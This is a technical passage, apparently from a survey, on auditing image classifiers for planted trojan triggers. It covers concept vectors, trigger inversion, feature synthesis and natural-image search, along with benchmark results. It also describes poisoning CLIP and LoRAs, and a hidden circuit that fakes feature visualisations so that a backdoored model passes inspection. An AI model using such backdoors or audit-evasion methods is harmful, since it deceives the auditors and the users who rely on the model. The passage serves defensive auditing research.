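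TCAV results can also depend on how the auditor builds the concept vector. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues tested the concept "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. TCAV scores at a late layer indicated that stripes made the network more likely to predict "tiger" and "leopard", but scores at earlier layers suggested that stripes had no effect. The linear classifier separated striped pictures from others with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested, so high accuracy does not rule out this inconsistency.

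To see how common such disagreements are, the researchers computed a consistency score that is 1 if every layer agrees on the direction of the effect and 0 if the layers split evenly. The average across 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes was 0.868. Only 2.1% of the scores were 0, but 14% were 0.5 or lower, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. The researchers recommend testing several layers. The published version of TextCAVs uses only one, so its users would have to train more maps to follow this advice.

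A vector can also represent more than its label suggests. The same researchers trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so it probably wasn't relying on the colour. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, as in the fork-and-plate problem. An auditor can detect this by computing the cosine similarity between the vectors of related concepts.

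Choosing different comparison pictures can also help. In a skin-cancer example, vectors for medical features separated pictures with the feature from random images with only 50 to 65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when the researchers replaced the random images with ones that doctors had marked as lacking the feature. For forks, the equivalent is to use pictures of laid tables without forks. Kim and colleagues also describe relative concept vectors, where the auditor fits pictures of forks directly against pictures of plates.

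A concept vector can also capture position. If all the example pictures have stripes on the right, the vector may stand for "stripes on the right" rather than stripes in general. An auditor who builds a concept from a suspected patch should therefore paste the patch in many places across the example pictures.

Finally, the TCAV score depends partly on which random pictures are used. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that the same concept might score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove, under fairly mild conditions, that the variance of the concept activation vector shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures, and experiments on several kinds of data support this. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as *N* grows, because the score counts only the signs of the images' sensitivities.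 Some sensitivities are so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can flip their sign.

The auditor can get a more stable score by repeating the test with *s* separate sets of random pictures and averaging the results, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/*s*. With 2,000 random pictures, it is therefore better to run the test 20 times with 100 each than once with all of them. To get a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many random pictures as possible in one run and taking the difference between the average activations of the concept pictures and the random pictures.

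TextCAVs needs no random pictures for each concept, so it avoids this source of variation, but it has others, such as the wording of the phrase and the images used to train *h*. An auditor can check these with little effort by trying "fork", "a fork" and "a photo of a fork", and by retraining the maps on different images.

### When there is no clean reference model

A reference for an ImageNet classifier is easy to find because many ImageNet classifiers are public. The reference doesn't need to be perfect, as long as it has learned roughly the same classes from roughly the same kind of data. But both models might have the same trojan, for instance because both developers downloaded the same poisoned images. Subtraction would then hide the trigger, so the reference should have a different origin if possible.

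There may be nothing to compare a specialised model with. An auditor who has trusted data can train a small reference model. Otherwise, the auditor has to go through the raw list and cross out the phrases that would be expected there. Nicolson and colleagues suggest leaving this to someone who knows the subject.

This takes longer than it sounds because clean models also respond to unexpected concepts. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared the concepts an ordinary ImageNet network uses for 26 classes with lists of valid ones. For every class, the network also used background or otherwise misleading features, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". An odd phrase near the top of a raw list is therefore only a reason to run a test.

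### Triggers that are hard to put into words

Many triggers don't have a name as obvious as "fork". An attacker can use a patch of coloured noise or a faint tint over the whole picture, which people would describe in different ways. Styles are hard to test for even when they have names. "Wood grain" might produce a vector for planks and tables when the trigger is a ladle repainted in brown streaks. After the 2024 competition, Casper and colleagues concluded that triggers of this kind "remain elusive", though they could not tell whether this was because of the tools or the triggers themselves.

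In these cases it makes sense to go back to pictures. TCAV can test any concept that the auditor can collect or make examples of. To test a style, the auditor could apply it to a few dozen varied photographs with a style-transfer program and use the unaltered photographs as the comparison set. The two sets would then differ only in style, so the vector shouldn't pick up planks or tables. The auditor needs a separate set of pictures for each style, though, which rules out testing thousands of styles.

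### When the trigger isn't on the list

Gaps in the vocabulary are the most serious weakness. Adding words helps, and with TextCAVs it takes almost no effort. A related word may also be enough, since the score for "cutlery" would probably rise along with the score for "fork". But the auditor cannot know when the list is complete.

Some newer methods instead start with what the network has learned and look for names afterwards. In SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues take each neuron, find the images that activate it most, and crop them to the relevant part. They average CLIP's vectors for the crops and compare the result with a list of phrases. If no phrase matches better than empty text, the neuron stays unlabelled and a person looks at its images. A gap in the vocabulary therefore shows up as an unlabelled neuron that matters for some class.

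The researchers tried this on the class "ox" and found unlabelled neurons that responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which appear in many of ImageNet's ox photographs. They then generated pictures that combined palm trees, an Indian person and a cart but contained no ox. The network ranked "ox" among its top five answers for more than half of these pictures. This learned association behaves much like a trojan with an everyday trigger, although nobody planted it.

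Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, do something similar with directions instead of single neurons. A program first finds a set of concept vectors without any word list, and CLIP then matches image crops for each vector against a list of 20,000 English words. The names are usually sensible, but in a test with known answers, the method named the vector for frogs "mating". An auditor should therefore look at the crops as well as the words.

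Another possible starting point is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues note that SemanticLens could label such features too, although they worked with neurons. Some evidence suggests that a trojan would be visible at this level. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), a planted patch changed the concepts that parts of a poisoned CLIP model responded to, but made little difference in a cleanly trained model.

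These methods avoid the gap in the word list, but the image collection may have a gap of its own. ImageNet contains many forks, so a neuron that responds to forks will have them among its top images. If the collection has no images of an attacker's own sticker, the top images for a neuron that responds to that sticker could be an uninformative mixture.

All the text-based methods also depend on CLIP, which attackers can poison too. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites an attack that succeeded by altering 0.01% of CLIP's training samples. The risk to an audit seems small, because the clean pictures used to train the maps are unlikely to contain a trigger planted in CLIP. Repeating the search with a second, independently trained CLIP model would reduce it further.

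*TokenScanner* (2026) checks LoRAs, small add-ons that people download to customise an image generator, for trojans that particular words in the prompt activate. It measures how strongly an add-on responds to every token, or word fragment, that the generator accepts, and compares the results with those from harmless add-ons. This list of tokens is complete because a prompt can only contain tokens from the generator's fixed vocabulary, but an image classifier accepts any arrangement of pixels, so no list of words can cover every trigger that an attacker might choose.

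## Synthesising images of an unknown trigger

Feature synthesis isn't limited by gaps in a word list, because it relies only on the network's response. If forks trigger "cicada" in the trojaned ResNet-50, an image synthesised to be classified as "cicada" may look like a fork, but it may also look like a cicada or coloured static. The methods differ mainly in how they try to avoid the last two outcomes.

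### The common recipe

The auditor picks a target class *t* and a starting patch *p*, usually random pixels. The program pastes the patch into an ordinary photograph, which gives a picture *x*′, and measures the loss

L(*x*′, *t*) = −log *f*ₜ(*x*′),

where *f*ₜ(*x*′) is the probability that the network assigns to class *t*. The loss is zero when the network is certain of *t* and grows as the probability falls. The network's weights stay fixed, and the program uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the pixels of the patch. It changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, pastes the patch into other photographs, and repeats this many times.

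With nothing else in the formula, the result is usually noise. As Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found in *Feature Visualization* (2017), careful tuning of the step size doesn't cure this. The program therefore minimises

L(*x*′, *t*) + λR(*p*),

averaged over many photographs. R is a penalty for patches that people would find hard to read, and λ sets how much it counts. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is large for static and small for a picture made of smooth regions.

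### Too little constraint or too much

The noise appears because the network classifies a great many images as "cicada", and most of them don't look like anything. Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to layers that shrink the image, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also think the noise is closely related to adversarial examples. Since clean networks have those too, a patch of static that the network classifies as "cicada" is not evidence of a trojan.

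A penalty on fine detail is a fairly weak constraint. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture at random before each step, so that a pattern stops working if it depends on the exact position of every pixel. A much stronger constraint is to restrict the program to pictures that an image generator can produce. The strongest is to search through real photographs instead of synthesising pictures.

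Strong constraints make the pictures clearer but can also make them misleading. Suppose the network responds to thin parallel bars, and the generator can draw forks, combs and fences but not bare bars. The auditor might then see a convincing fork, much of whose shape comes from the generator. Weak constraints leave the pictures less clear and can also hide the trigger. Olah and colleagues note that penalising fine detail discourages real edges along with the noise, and the prongs of a fork are mostly edges.

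No value of λ removes this trade-off. It makes sense to run several methods with different constraints, because a feature that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one method.

### Drawing a cicada instead of a fork

The auditor may learn nothing about a trojan even from a readable picture, because the program can lower the loss by drawing a real cicada's wings.

The 2023 benchmark is fairly easy in this respect. The roughly 850 relabelled fork pictures were added to only about 1,280 pictures of real cicadas, so forks appeared in about 40% of the "cicada" images during fine-tuning. If an attacker relabelled only 50 pictures, that share would fall to 4%, and the fork would presumably be less prominent relative to the wings in synthesised images.

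The usual way of choosing pictures may make the problem worse. Casper and colleagues kept only the ten best of 100 pictures. If wings lower the loss more than forks do, this discards the pictures of forks. An auditor could instead group the pictures by how similar they look and inspect at least one from each group.

### Searching for the smallest mask

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, let the program choose the trigger's position and size as well as its colours. It searches for a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Together they change a photograph *x* into

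*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ.

Where the mask is 0, the photograph stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it completely. Values in between blend the two. They also let the program adjust the mask gradually, which it couldn't do if each pixel were simply on or off. The program then minimises

L(*x*′, *t*) + λ Σ*m*,

averaged over clean photographs, where Σ*m* is the sum of all the mask's values. According to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), most later trigger-inversion methods build on this split into a mask and a pattern.

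The size penalty relies on a trojan being a shortcut. Getting a network to classify any photograph as a "bullfrog" should normally take a large change, but in the trojaned network a small smiley face is enough. The size of the smallest mask for each class can therefore also be used to test for a trojan. The penalty makes the method somewhat less likely to draw the target class itself, since a whole frog takes up more room than a smiley face.

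This method suits the fork less well. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the clean photographs. Real forks work on far fewer, so the search has to produce a much more effective trigger than a fork. The result might be an exaggerated fork, but it could just as easily be part of a cicada or a patch of noise.

Even when the trigger is simple, the recovered version can differ a good deal from the attacker's. In one face-recognition network, the trigger was a white square of 576 pixels, but Wang and colleagues recovered a mask that added up to only 171. In another network, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. It covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered mask added up to 311 and was in a different part of the picture. Yet all the recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images. Wang and colleagues suggest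 that networks don't learn a trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes any pixels that aren't needed. The recovered pattern can therefore show correctly what the network responds to without helping to identify the trigger.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, examined what this kind of search returns when it goes wrong. In networks for traffic signs, the false triggers were often scattered or very large, and some covered up the sign. Even when the search found the real trigger, it could add irrelevant pixels around it. TABOR has a penalty for each of these faults:

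- Large triggers: R₁ = λ₁E(*m*) + λ₂E((1 − *m*) · Δ), where E is the sum of two standard measures of size, the L1 and L2 norms. The second term discourages the program from leaving stray colours outside the mask.
- Scattered triggers: R₂ = λ₃s(*m*) + λ₄s((1 − *m*) · Δ), where s adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels.
- Triggers that cover the object: R₃ = λ₅L((1 − *m*) · *x*, *y*), where *y* is the photograph's true class. If the program blanks out the masked area, the network should still recognise what is in the picture.
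- Irrelevant pixels: R₄ = λ₆L(*m* · Δ, *t*). The trigger on an otherwise blank picture should be enough to produce the target class.

The program adds all four penalties to the original loss. It starts with small values of the six λs, multiplies them by a fixed factor whenever the trigger causes misclassification often enough, and divides them by the same factor otherwise. This continues until the penalties stabilise.

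These penalties rest on assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the picture, whereas the patches in the 2023 benchmark can appear anywhere, including on top of the main object. R₄ is a poor fit for the green star because the star isn't supposed to work on a blank background. R₄ also doesn't prevent the program from drawing the target class, since a tiny cicada on a blank background would satisfy it well.

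Casper and colleagues gave TABOR a reasonable test. They first reproduced its published results on small triggers and then retuned it for their own trojans. For the style trojans, they used a uniform mask and relaxed the penalties so that the changes could cover the whole image. The results still looked like noise.

### Optimising a whole picture

Feature visualisation optimises an entire picture, without a background photograph. To investigate "cicada", the program maximises *z*ₜ(*p*), the class score before the network turns scores into probabilities. Olah and colleagues got better pictures this way than by maximising the probability. One common explanation is that the probability of "cicada" also rises when a picture lowers the scores of the other classes, so the program can increase it without drawing anything related to cicadas.

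Without a background, the auditor cannot specify a source class. The program can search for what produces "orangutan", but the auditor cannot restrict that search to what produces it on a wallet.

Casper and colleagues tested two ways of representing the picture. In both, the program adjusts a set of numbers θ, from which a fixed procedure P draws the picture, and it maximises

*z*ₜ(P(θ)).

In the Fourier version, θ gives the strengths of waves that add up to the picture, from broad ones that span it to very fine ones. The program scales the waves so that broad and fine ones have equal energy. Any picture is still possible, and the same pictures still score best. But many pictures are local optima, which no small change improves, and the new representation affects which one the program reaches.

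The alternative is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, which Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) describe in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*. This is a small network that receives the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour:

(*x*, *y*) → (red, green, blue).

Here θ is the small network's weights. Because the same weights colour every pixel, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and isolated specks are hard to produce. Large shapes appear first and finer details later. Unlike the Fourier version, the small network restricts what the program can draw, and this seems to have helped. In the 2023 survey, CPPN pictures of the target class were among the most useful, and Fourier pictures were among the least.

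With either representation, the image is optimised only for the highest cicada score, so it may show a cicada rather than the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore also tried visualising neurons inside the network, one of which might respond to forks. They took the layer just before the class scores, doubled each neuron's activation in turn on the validation images, and chose the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target score most on average.

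This way of choosing neurons may have worked against them. At that layer the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so doubling the activation *a*ⱼ of neuron *j* raises the score by

*w*ₜⱼ · 2*a*ⱼ − *w*ₜⱼ · *a*ⱼ = *w*ₜⱼ · *a*ⱼ,

where *w*ₜⱼ is the neuron's weight for the target class. The ranking thus depends on the weight multiplied by the neuron's average activation. A neuron that responded only to forks would be inactive on nearly all the validation images, which would give it a tiny average and a low rank even if its weight were large. An auditor who has the network from before the fine-tuning could compare the two sets of weights and look at the neurons whose weight for "cicada" rose most.

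Casper and colleagues offer other reasons for the poor results. Networks generally represent a feature with several neurons, and looking at ten separate neurons brings in many irrelevant features. Olah and colleagues had already found a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

### Patches that work on any background

An adversarial patch is a small picture that makes a network give a chosen answer when someone adds it to a scene. To make one, the program fixes the size of the patch and optimises its pixels over random photographs *x*, positions *l* and transformations τ such as rotations:

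minimise the average of L(A(*x*, *p*, *l*, τ), *t*) + λTV(*p*).

A is the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it in, and TV is total variation. The program does not search for a mask, so the formula does not favour small triggers or ones in a particular place. If the auditor suspects a source class, the program can restrict the backgrounds to photographs from that class. For example, if the backgrounds are all wallets, a green star that makes the classifier output "orangutan" receives the full score even if it has no effect on photographs of anything else.

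The patch only has to work alongside other objects, but a small pair of wings may still meet that requirement, and this formula does not penalise them.

Randomly positioning and rotating the patches during optimisation does not make them easy to interpret. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau et al., 2021) compared patches optimised pixel by pixel, like these, with several made using an image generator. The pixel-optimised patches had more fine-grained noise and fewer coherent objects. They were also the least effective at fooling the network, which was surprising because setting every pixel freely allows more possible images than using a generator. The generator probably makes it easier to find large, coherent shapes, which remain effective when moved and rotated.

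### Drawing the patch with an image generator

Their alternative, the robust feature-level adversary, relies on BigGAN, a generator that turns random numbers and a class label into something like a photograph. Like a classifier, it does this in layers. The program lets BigGAN start drawing a picture, then adds a set of changes δ to the activations at one of its layers, and the remaining layers turn the result into a patch G(δ). It minimises

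L(A(*x*, G(δ), *l*, τ), *t*) + R(G(δ)),

again averaged over photographs, positions and transformations. The program never touches individual pixels. Changing a few activations in the generator tends to change shapes and textures, so it can add something like stripes or a round object in a single step.

An example from an ordinary ResNet-50 shows why using a generator helps. A pixel-level patch that made the network label bees as flies had no recognisable content, but the generator's patch contained coloured circles. The researchers guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect. When they pasted a photograph of one next to a bee, the network's label changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

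To keep the program from drawing the target class, Casper and colleagues added what they call disguise terms. The full penalty for a patch *p* is

R(*p*) = λ₁TV(*p*) + λ₂D(*p*) + λ₃H(*p*) − λ₄L′(*p*, *t*).

D comes from the discriminator, the network that learned to tell BigGAN's pictures from real photographs, and it is large when the patch looks fake. H is the entropy of a second classifier's output. It is small when that classifier is confident about what the patch shows, so this term favours patches that look like one definite thing. L′ is the second classifier's loss for the target class. Its minus sign means that the program favours patches with a large L′, which the second classifier does not classify as a cicada. Together, the terms favour a realistic picture of any object other than the target.

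The choice of second classifier matters a great deal when there may be a trojan. Casper and colleagues note that one could use the network under attack, although they used separate classifiers. In an audit, the suspect network would be a bad choice. It has learned to call forks cicadas, so it might judge a perfect picture of a fork to be a cicada, and the last term would then steer the program away from the correct answer. A clean reference model doesn't have this problem. (TABOR's R₄ pulls the other way, because it rewards a trigger for looking like the target class to the suspect network.)

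Casper and colleagues tested the terms by removing them in different combinations. For each version, they generated patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the network didn't classify as the target class when given the patch alone. Some versions produced patches that fooled the network more strongly, while others produced disguised patches more often, and the weights λ control this balance. They warn that adding requirements makes the patches less effective and slower to produce, and means someone has to look through more of them to find good ones.

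The patches don't seem to depend on tiny details. The researchers printed ten of the best and photographed each next to nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a toaster. The average confidence in the target class was 0.31, and they report that moving the patches from screen to paper reduced confidence by less than half.

The method's main limitation is its dependence on BigGAN. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, which contains plenty of forks but has no fork class, so BigGAN may draw forks less well than dogs. A better generator would produce clearer pictures, but it would also be better at turning a vague pattern that the classifier responds to into a specific and convincing object.

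### Training the generator itself

A single set of changes δ gives a single patch. In RFLA-Gen, which Casper and colleagues introduced with the 2023 benchmark, the program adjusts the generator's weights instead. In the same notation, it minimises

L(A(*x*, G_θ(*r*), *l*, τ), *t*),

plus any penalties, where θ now stands for the weights and the average also covers the generator's random inputs *r*. After this training, each new random input produces another patch for the same target class, with no further optimisation.

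For the cicada class, an auditor could generate hundreds of patches in this way and look for recurring objects. But patches from the same trained generator are not independent evidence. If one generator has learned to produce wings, its next hundred patches may well show wings too, so it is worth training several generators from different starting points. Casper and colleagues found that patches made this way look different from those of the earlier method, and that each method did better than the other on some trojans.

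RFLA-Gen2, the entry by Jieun Yun and colleagues in the 2024 competition, adds a term to the loss so that the patch doesn't resemble the target class. It also uses a clean model. The idea, as Casper and colleagues explain in their competition report, is that poisoning a network with forks may affect how it classifies things that look like forks, so the network may start to confuse some existing classes with "cicada".

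An auditor could look for this by running both models on the same clean photographs and recording how much probability they give to "cicada" for each class. Both would probably confuse cicadas with crickets, and subtracting the clean model's figures removes this shared confusion. If only the suspect model gives spatulas and wooden spoons a higher cicada probability, the trigger may be something with a handle. Yun's team trained the generator several times and rated the patches by how well they fooled the network. For everyday-object triggers, they also checked whether the model assigned the patch to one of the confused classes, which a picture of wings would probably fail.

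The entry set a new record in the survey and identified all four secret triggers. Two of its guesses, "wooden spoon" for the spoon and "flowerpot" for the potted plant, are ImageNet classes, which suggests that the comparison helped identify these triggers. If so, the method should be weaker for a trigger that resembles none of the 1,000 classes, such as an attacker's own logo.

### Asking for pictures that differ

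Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow entered Prototype Generation, which goes back to optimising the pixels of a whole picture. Its only constraints are random transformations and a light penalty on fine detail. They kept these weak because a generator might add plausible details that have little to do with the network.

To avoid getting ten pictures of wings, they included a diversity term that rewards the pictures in a batch for showing different features. There are several ways to write such a term. Olah and colleagues measure how often each pair of feature detectors in a layer is active in the same places, which gives a table G for each picture, and they maximise

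−Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

over all pairs of pictures *a* and *b*. The cosine is 1 if two pictures have the same mixture of textures and shapes, and smaller if the mixtures differ. Ideally, once some pictures in the batch show wings and others show tree bark, it pays for another one to show a fork. But the pressure to be different can also bring in unrelated details, and Olah and colleagues give the example of eyes that appear for no good reason.

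Tagade and Rumbelow also changed the main objective. They had found that maximising the class score tended to hide subtle features, including trojans, behind the strong natural ones, so they switched to cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. If one vector is the list of all the class scores, for instance, and the other has a 1 for "cicada" and 0 everywhere else, the cosine similarity is

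*z*ₜ / √(Σₖ *z*ₖ²).

Doubling every score leaves this value unchanged, so raising all the scores of a strong cicada picture in proportion doesn't improve the result. A picture of a fork that produces a modest cicada score and little else can then compete with the cicada picture.

Even so, the two entrants report that natural features of the target class still dominated many of their images. They think that the method would need larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity term, and that this may make it hard to use at scale. A class with many natural features needs a large batch before a planted feature has much chance of appearing, and the auditor doesn't know how large the batch must be.

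### Estimating, describing and repainting

FEUD, an entry from Carnegie Mellon University, first searches for the trigger under weak constraints and makes it readable in a later stage.

The method starts with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, optimised much like an adversarial patch. According to the notes Moore and Shriver published with their code, the user supplies five pictures that show the most important features of the target class. The loss function penalises the patch for moving closer to these pictures. For the cicada class, this penalty would steer the patch away from wings. Further terms reduce total variation and increase contrast.

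Next, a tool based on CLIP writes a caption for the blurry patch. Finally, a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, uses the caption to repaint the patch as a clear picture. Casper and colleagues considered FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the competition.

For the cicada class, the caption describes a fork on a plate. The fork is the correct trigger, and the plate is the same companion object that complicated the search with concept vectors. The table summarises the captions for all twelve disclosed trojans.

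| Trigger | Target class | What the caption describes |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | A yellow object with a face |
| Clownfish | Albatross | A clownfish in water |
| Green star | Orangutan | A green star |
| Strawberry | Goose | A bitten piece of fruit |
| Jaguar (style) | Vizsla | A dog in the grass with a toy |
| Elephant skin (style) | Ice cream | A plate of food with bananas |
| Jellybeans (style) | Ruler | A dog in a basket with a cake |
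| Wood grain (style) | Capuchin | Birds on a tree branch |
| Fork | Cicada | A fork on a plate |
| Apple | Bucket | Hands holding a blue and green object |
| Sandwich | Cellphone | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato |
| Donut | Spoonbill | Three donuts in a bag |

Seven of the eight captions for patches and everyday objects name the trigger or something close to it, but none of the four captions for styles does. The entrants knew these twelve triggers and could tune FEUD to them, so the four secret triggers are a fairer test. They used FEUD to identify three of these, and guessed "basket" for the fourth, which was "carrot".

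The image synthesised for the jaguar trojan probably shows the target class, vizsla, because its caption describes a dog. This happened even though the program was given five pictures to avoid resembling. A 64-by-64 patch is also poorly suited to reproducing a style trigger, which covers the whole picture.

Repainting makes mistakes like this harder to notice. The blurry patch is visibly ambiguous, but a diffusion model can turn a wrong caption into a sharp picture of the wrong object. The diffusion model also gets no feedback from the suspect network, so its picture may lack whatever made the patch effective. An auditor should keep the original patch and paste both versions into the same photographs. If the original patch produces the label "cicada" and the repainted fork doesn't, the fork may have come from the caption and the diffusion model, and the auditor needs to test photographs of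 real forks.

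## Searching real images and confirming a suspected trigger

A synthesised picture that looks like a fork suggests but doesn't show that forks trigger the label "cicada". People may misread the picture, or the network may be responding to another detail that nobody noticed. Searching for real photographs with the same effect makes a suspicion easier to put into words, but the auditor still has to test it on the model.

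### Why a synthetic picture is only a hypothesis

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn from synthesised pictures. Participants saw pictures synthesised to produce the strongest or weakest possible response in one feature map, which is the set of activations a single convolutional filter produces across an image. They then chose which of two photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples were real photographs instead, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. People who knew the technique did no better than laypeople.

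This comparison may slightly favour photographs, because participants had to judge photographs. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested people on what causes a unit to respond and found no such gap. Accuracy was about 67% with synthesised pictures and 66 to 67% with the alternatives, only slightly better than with no examples. Photographs seem to make a feature easier to recognise, but they don't necessarily help people identify which part of the picture matters.

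A network can also respond to something in a synthesised picture that people don't see. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for signs of this in ordinary networks. If a synthesised "cat" gets a high cat score because it shows paws and whiskers, it should activate much the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. The researchers found that the network processed synthesised pictures largely along different paths from photographs, so such a picture can get a high score without showing what makes the network recognise real cats.

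Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network's weights can fake its visualisations. They added a small circuit to each output that distinguishes photographs from synthesised pictures with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit passes on the normal score for photographs, but for synthesised pictures it passes on the response to something else, so visualising "feather" might produce a donut. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An attacker who can only poison training data couldn't add this circuit directly, but a supplier of finished models could. The visualisation of "cicada" would then look harmless while forks still triggered that label. Geirhos and colleagues think such an attack may rarely be plausible, but it gives auditors another reason to test real photographs, because the circuit leaves their scores unchanged.

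### How SNAFUE finds photographs

SNAFUE stands for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, in this case the activations of the network's penultimate layer. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes the procedure for one target class as follows.

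1. Synthesise 30 patches with an image generator and keep the 10 that fool the network most.
2. Collect natural patches. The researchers used 265,457 small images from ImageNet's validation set and several other collections, without needing labels. (The collections they list add up to only about 245,000, so one of the figures must be wrong.)
3. Run every patch through the suspect network and record its embedding.
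4. Weight the embeddings of the synthetic patches, as explained below.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between each natural patch and each synthetic one. Drop natural patches for which the network already ranks the target class among its top ten answers, and keep the 300 that are most similar to any synthetic patch.
6. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs, and keep the 10 that raise the network's confidence in the target class most.

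The similarity search saves a lot of computation. Pasting all 265,457 patches into 50 photographs would take about 13.3 million runs of the network, while screening 300 patches takes 15,000 runs. The natural patches also need to be embedded only once, regardless of the number of target classes.

Synthesising patches takes most of the time, but the researchers found that the final results were about equally good with anywhere from 4 to 64 of them. They think this is because the synthetic patches were redundant. Using only a few saves time, but if they are redundant, they may all miss the same weakness. Screening more natural patches did improve the results.

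### What the weights do

SNAFUE uses two sets of weights. One favours activations that are similar across the ten synthetic patches. If activation *j* has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ across them, its weight is

*w*ⱼ = 1 − σⱼ/μⱼ if σⱼ ≤ μⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

An activation with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the standard deviation were 3 instead, the weight would be 0.

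This makes sense if all the patches fool the network in the same way, but it could hide a trojan. Suppose an activation has a fixed value when a patch contains something fork-like and is zero otherwise. If only one of the ten patches contains a fork, the standard deviation is about 3.2 times the mean, so the weight is 0. The weight stays at 0 until at least six patches contain a fork. So if most of the patches show a cicada's wings, the search ignores the forks in the others. An auditor could avoid this by grouping similar patches and running a separate search for each group.

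The other set of weights is meant to give more influence to the synthetic patches that work best. If δᵢ is the average amount by which patch *i* raises the network's confidence in the target class, its weight is

*h*ᵢ = (δᵢ − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min).

For three patches with gains of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the weights are 0, 0.6 and 1. As the procedure is written, however, the only effect of these weights is to remove the first patch. The procedure multiplies a patch's whole embedding by *h*ᵢ, which changes only its length, and cosine similarity does not depend on length. A patch with a weight of 0.6 therefore counts as much as one with a weight of 1. Multiplying the similarities by *h*ᵢ instead would have the effect the researchers seem to have intended.

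The filter in step 5 is a bigger concern for finding trojans. It is meant to exclude pictures of real cicadas, but because it relies on the suspect network, it may also exclude photographs of forks. A clean reference model would be safer here, as with the disguise terms for synthesised patches.

The filter might help explain a disappointing result on the 2023 benchmark. Casper and colleagues ran a version of the search that included the four patch triggers among the natural patches. Although the search only had to pick out an exact copy of the trigger, its final ten images included the trigger for just two of the four trojans.

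### Copy/paste tests on an ordinary classifier

A copy/paste attack pastes one natural image into another to cause a misclassification. One example is the traffic light that made a classifier label a bee as a fly. To find it, Casper and colleagues searched synthesised patches by eye for any that resembled a real object, then tried pictures of that object, using no more than ten for most of their attacks.

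SNAFUE automates this search, so a person only has to describe the results. The researchers tested it on a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) with no planted trojans. They knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks from earlier work, and SNAFUE found working patches for all nine. In most cases, the patches showed features similar to those in the original attacks.

They then ran two larger experiments. In one, they paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. In the other, they tried to make the network classify ten types of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. They were interested in clothing because pedestrians wear it, and a car that mistakes a pedestrian for something else is dangerous. A patch's success rate is the share of source-class photographs the network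 assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share without it.

| | Similar classes | Clothing and traffic classes |
|---|---|---|
| Source-target pairs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with at least 50% success | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The best patch reached 50% for 963 of the 5,000 pairs of similar classes, which is 19.3%, although the paper prints 19.5%. Many of the findings were easy to describe. Adding a cat made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and adding a young child made it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. Parallel lines made it more likely to classify an image as a spatula.

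The researchers also ran a control using patches cut from the centre of target-class photographs, with the same amount of screening. Of these, 10.4% reached 50% success, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's natural patches. Unsurprisingly, the natural patches were less effective than pieces of target-class images. The control is more useful as a warning that a patch can succeed without revealing much about the network. For example, SNAFUE found that pictures of African elephants make the network predict Indian elephants, which tells an auditor very little because the two animals look alike.

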